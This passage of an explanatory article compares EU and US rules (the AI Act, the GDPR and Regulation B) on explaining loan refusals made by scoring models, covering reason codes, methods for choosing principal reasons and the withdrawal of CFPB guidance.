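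It is doubtful that Article 86 helps a loan applicant yet, for two reasons. First, the postponed rules include Section 1 of Chapter III, which classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, though an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of such systems. Second, under a transitional rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules start only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that would exclude every loan model now in use until its developers redesign it. (Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) An applicant who asks in December 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR if a program decided alone, but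 may have no strong claim under either law if an officer decided.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports that the grace period also covers Article 26(11), the lender's separate duty to inform people, so she may not know there was a program to ask about.

### Principal reasons in the United States

US law has a narrower duty that applies whether a person or a program refuses the credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. When a lender refuses an application, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the rule, as reproduced by BankersOnline, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score, so it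 would not be enough to tell the loan applicant that she got 0.62 and needed 0.5 or less.

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes two purposes for this duty: lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants should learn where their credit falls short. Giving the word "lost" as a reason serves the first purpose much better than the second, because a lender that had to write it on thousands of notices would soon find out that its model was bad, but an applicant can't improve her finances by avoiding a word.

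### A fixed vocabulary of reasons

Most lenders don't have to write an explanation from scratch. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample notices, and the first has a checklist of 23 reasons followed by "Other, specify". The reasons include "Length of residence", "Bankruptcy" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders call these standard phrases reason codes. They are short and can be understood without knowing statistics. They also use concepts that a lender's staff and customers already share, unlike the output of most concept-finding software.

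A lender might tick a familiar phrase that isn't true. The loan model uses neither "Temporary or irregular employment" nor "Length of employment", though both seem to fit a woman who lost one job in May and started another in June. The CFPB says that if the listed reasons are not the factors actually used, ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Our lender would have to tick "Other" and write in the actual reason.

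The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with her creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. So if the actual reason was the word "lost", the lender must say so, even though a month out of work would sound more plausible.

What it does not require is much of an explanation. The lender need not describe "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The American notice could be as brief as this:

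> Thank you for your application. We regret that we cannot approve your loan request. Principal reason: Other (the word "lost" in your written statement).

A standard paragraph about discrimination would follow, with the name of the responsible federal agency. The applicant learns which factor mattered but has to guess that leaving out the word would have changed the decision.

### Choosing the principal reason

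A scoring system may use dozens of factors, and the lender has to decide which were the principal ones. The CFPB accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below other applicants. The first compares her with applicants who only just passed, and the second compares her with all applicants.

The approved applicants closest to the loan model's cut-off used neither "lost" nor "new". Compared with them, the applicant scores 2.0 points lower for "lost" and 1.0 point higher for "new". If 40% of all applicants wrote "lost", the word lowered their average score by 0.8 points, so by the second method she is 1.2 points behind. Both methods select "lost". The SHAP value for the word was the same 1.2 points, because the two calculations match for a model that simply adds up its factors.

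In other cases the methods can disagree. Suppose another lender awards points for two factors, and a refused applicant has these:

| | Income | Length of residence |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 5 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 20 | 11 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 13 |

The applicant is 10 points behind the first group on income and 6 on residence, and 6 points behind the second group on income and 8 on residence. If the lender gives only one reason, it could be income if she is compared with the first group, or residence if she is compared with the second. The two reasons answer different contrastive questions, and the lender need not tell her in the notice which question it was answering. Listing both reasons would avoid the problem here, though the CFPB advises that giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful.

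### The guidance on complex models

Regulation B's methods suit a system that gives each factor its own points. A neural network doesn't work that way, and lenders wondered what they had to tell people when they couldn't follow their own models. The CFPB answered in a circular in May 2022. According to Chase's *CFPB*, a summary for bankers, the circular confirmed that lenders must still give reasons even though they may not fully understand their models.

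The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders using AI or other complex models cannot rely on the sample checklist when its reasons are not accurate or specific. For instance, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the agency objected to issuing such guidance in general and did not criticize what these documents contained. The law, Regulation B and its official interpretation did not change. NCLC advises lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in playing down the withdrawal, but on this point the texts support it. The ban on ticking the nearest reason on a form and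 the duty to disclose a puzzling reason are both in the official material, and neither makes an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have a plain statement that "we don't understand our model" is no defence. They also have less to fear from the CFPB, which told them it was reducing enforcement.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help an applicant whose information a clerk had mistyped more than one whose information was accurate but who was refused because of a problem with the model.

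### Does anyone have to prove it?

The EU explanation must describe what the company actually applied, and the American reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender's false letter about a month out of work would break both rules. But neither rule requires a lender to run a faithfulness test before it sends a letter, or sets a minimum score for explanations.

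The court in Vienna asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the explanation for herself. It warned that the right would otherwise be useless, since any company could give false information. The Court of Justice told the firm to explain how it had reached the actual result and why that differed from the score it had sent her, but did not give her the expert's list. Data protection authorities and courts are mainly responsible for checking explanations, and they can require a company to hand over what they need. CK had grounds for suspicion because she was refused despite a good score, but the lender's false letter would give the loan applicant no reason to doubt it.

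The two letters also need different evidence. In the American notice, the lender claims only that a factor was among the most important, and might try to support this with SHAP if the model is a neural network. In the European letter, the lender claims that a particular change would have reversed the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP can be a poor guide to the effect of such a change, so the lender should test it directly.

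The GDPR's standard for understanding applies to the text, which must be in plain language and a form the person can follow. Regulation B requires even less, despite its educational purpose. Neither requires a lender to test its letters on readers. An applicant who misread either of the letters above as saying she was refused because she had lost her job could use her appeal to prove that she is back at work.
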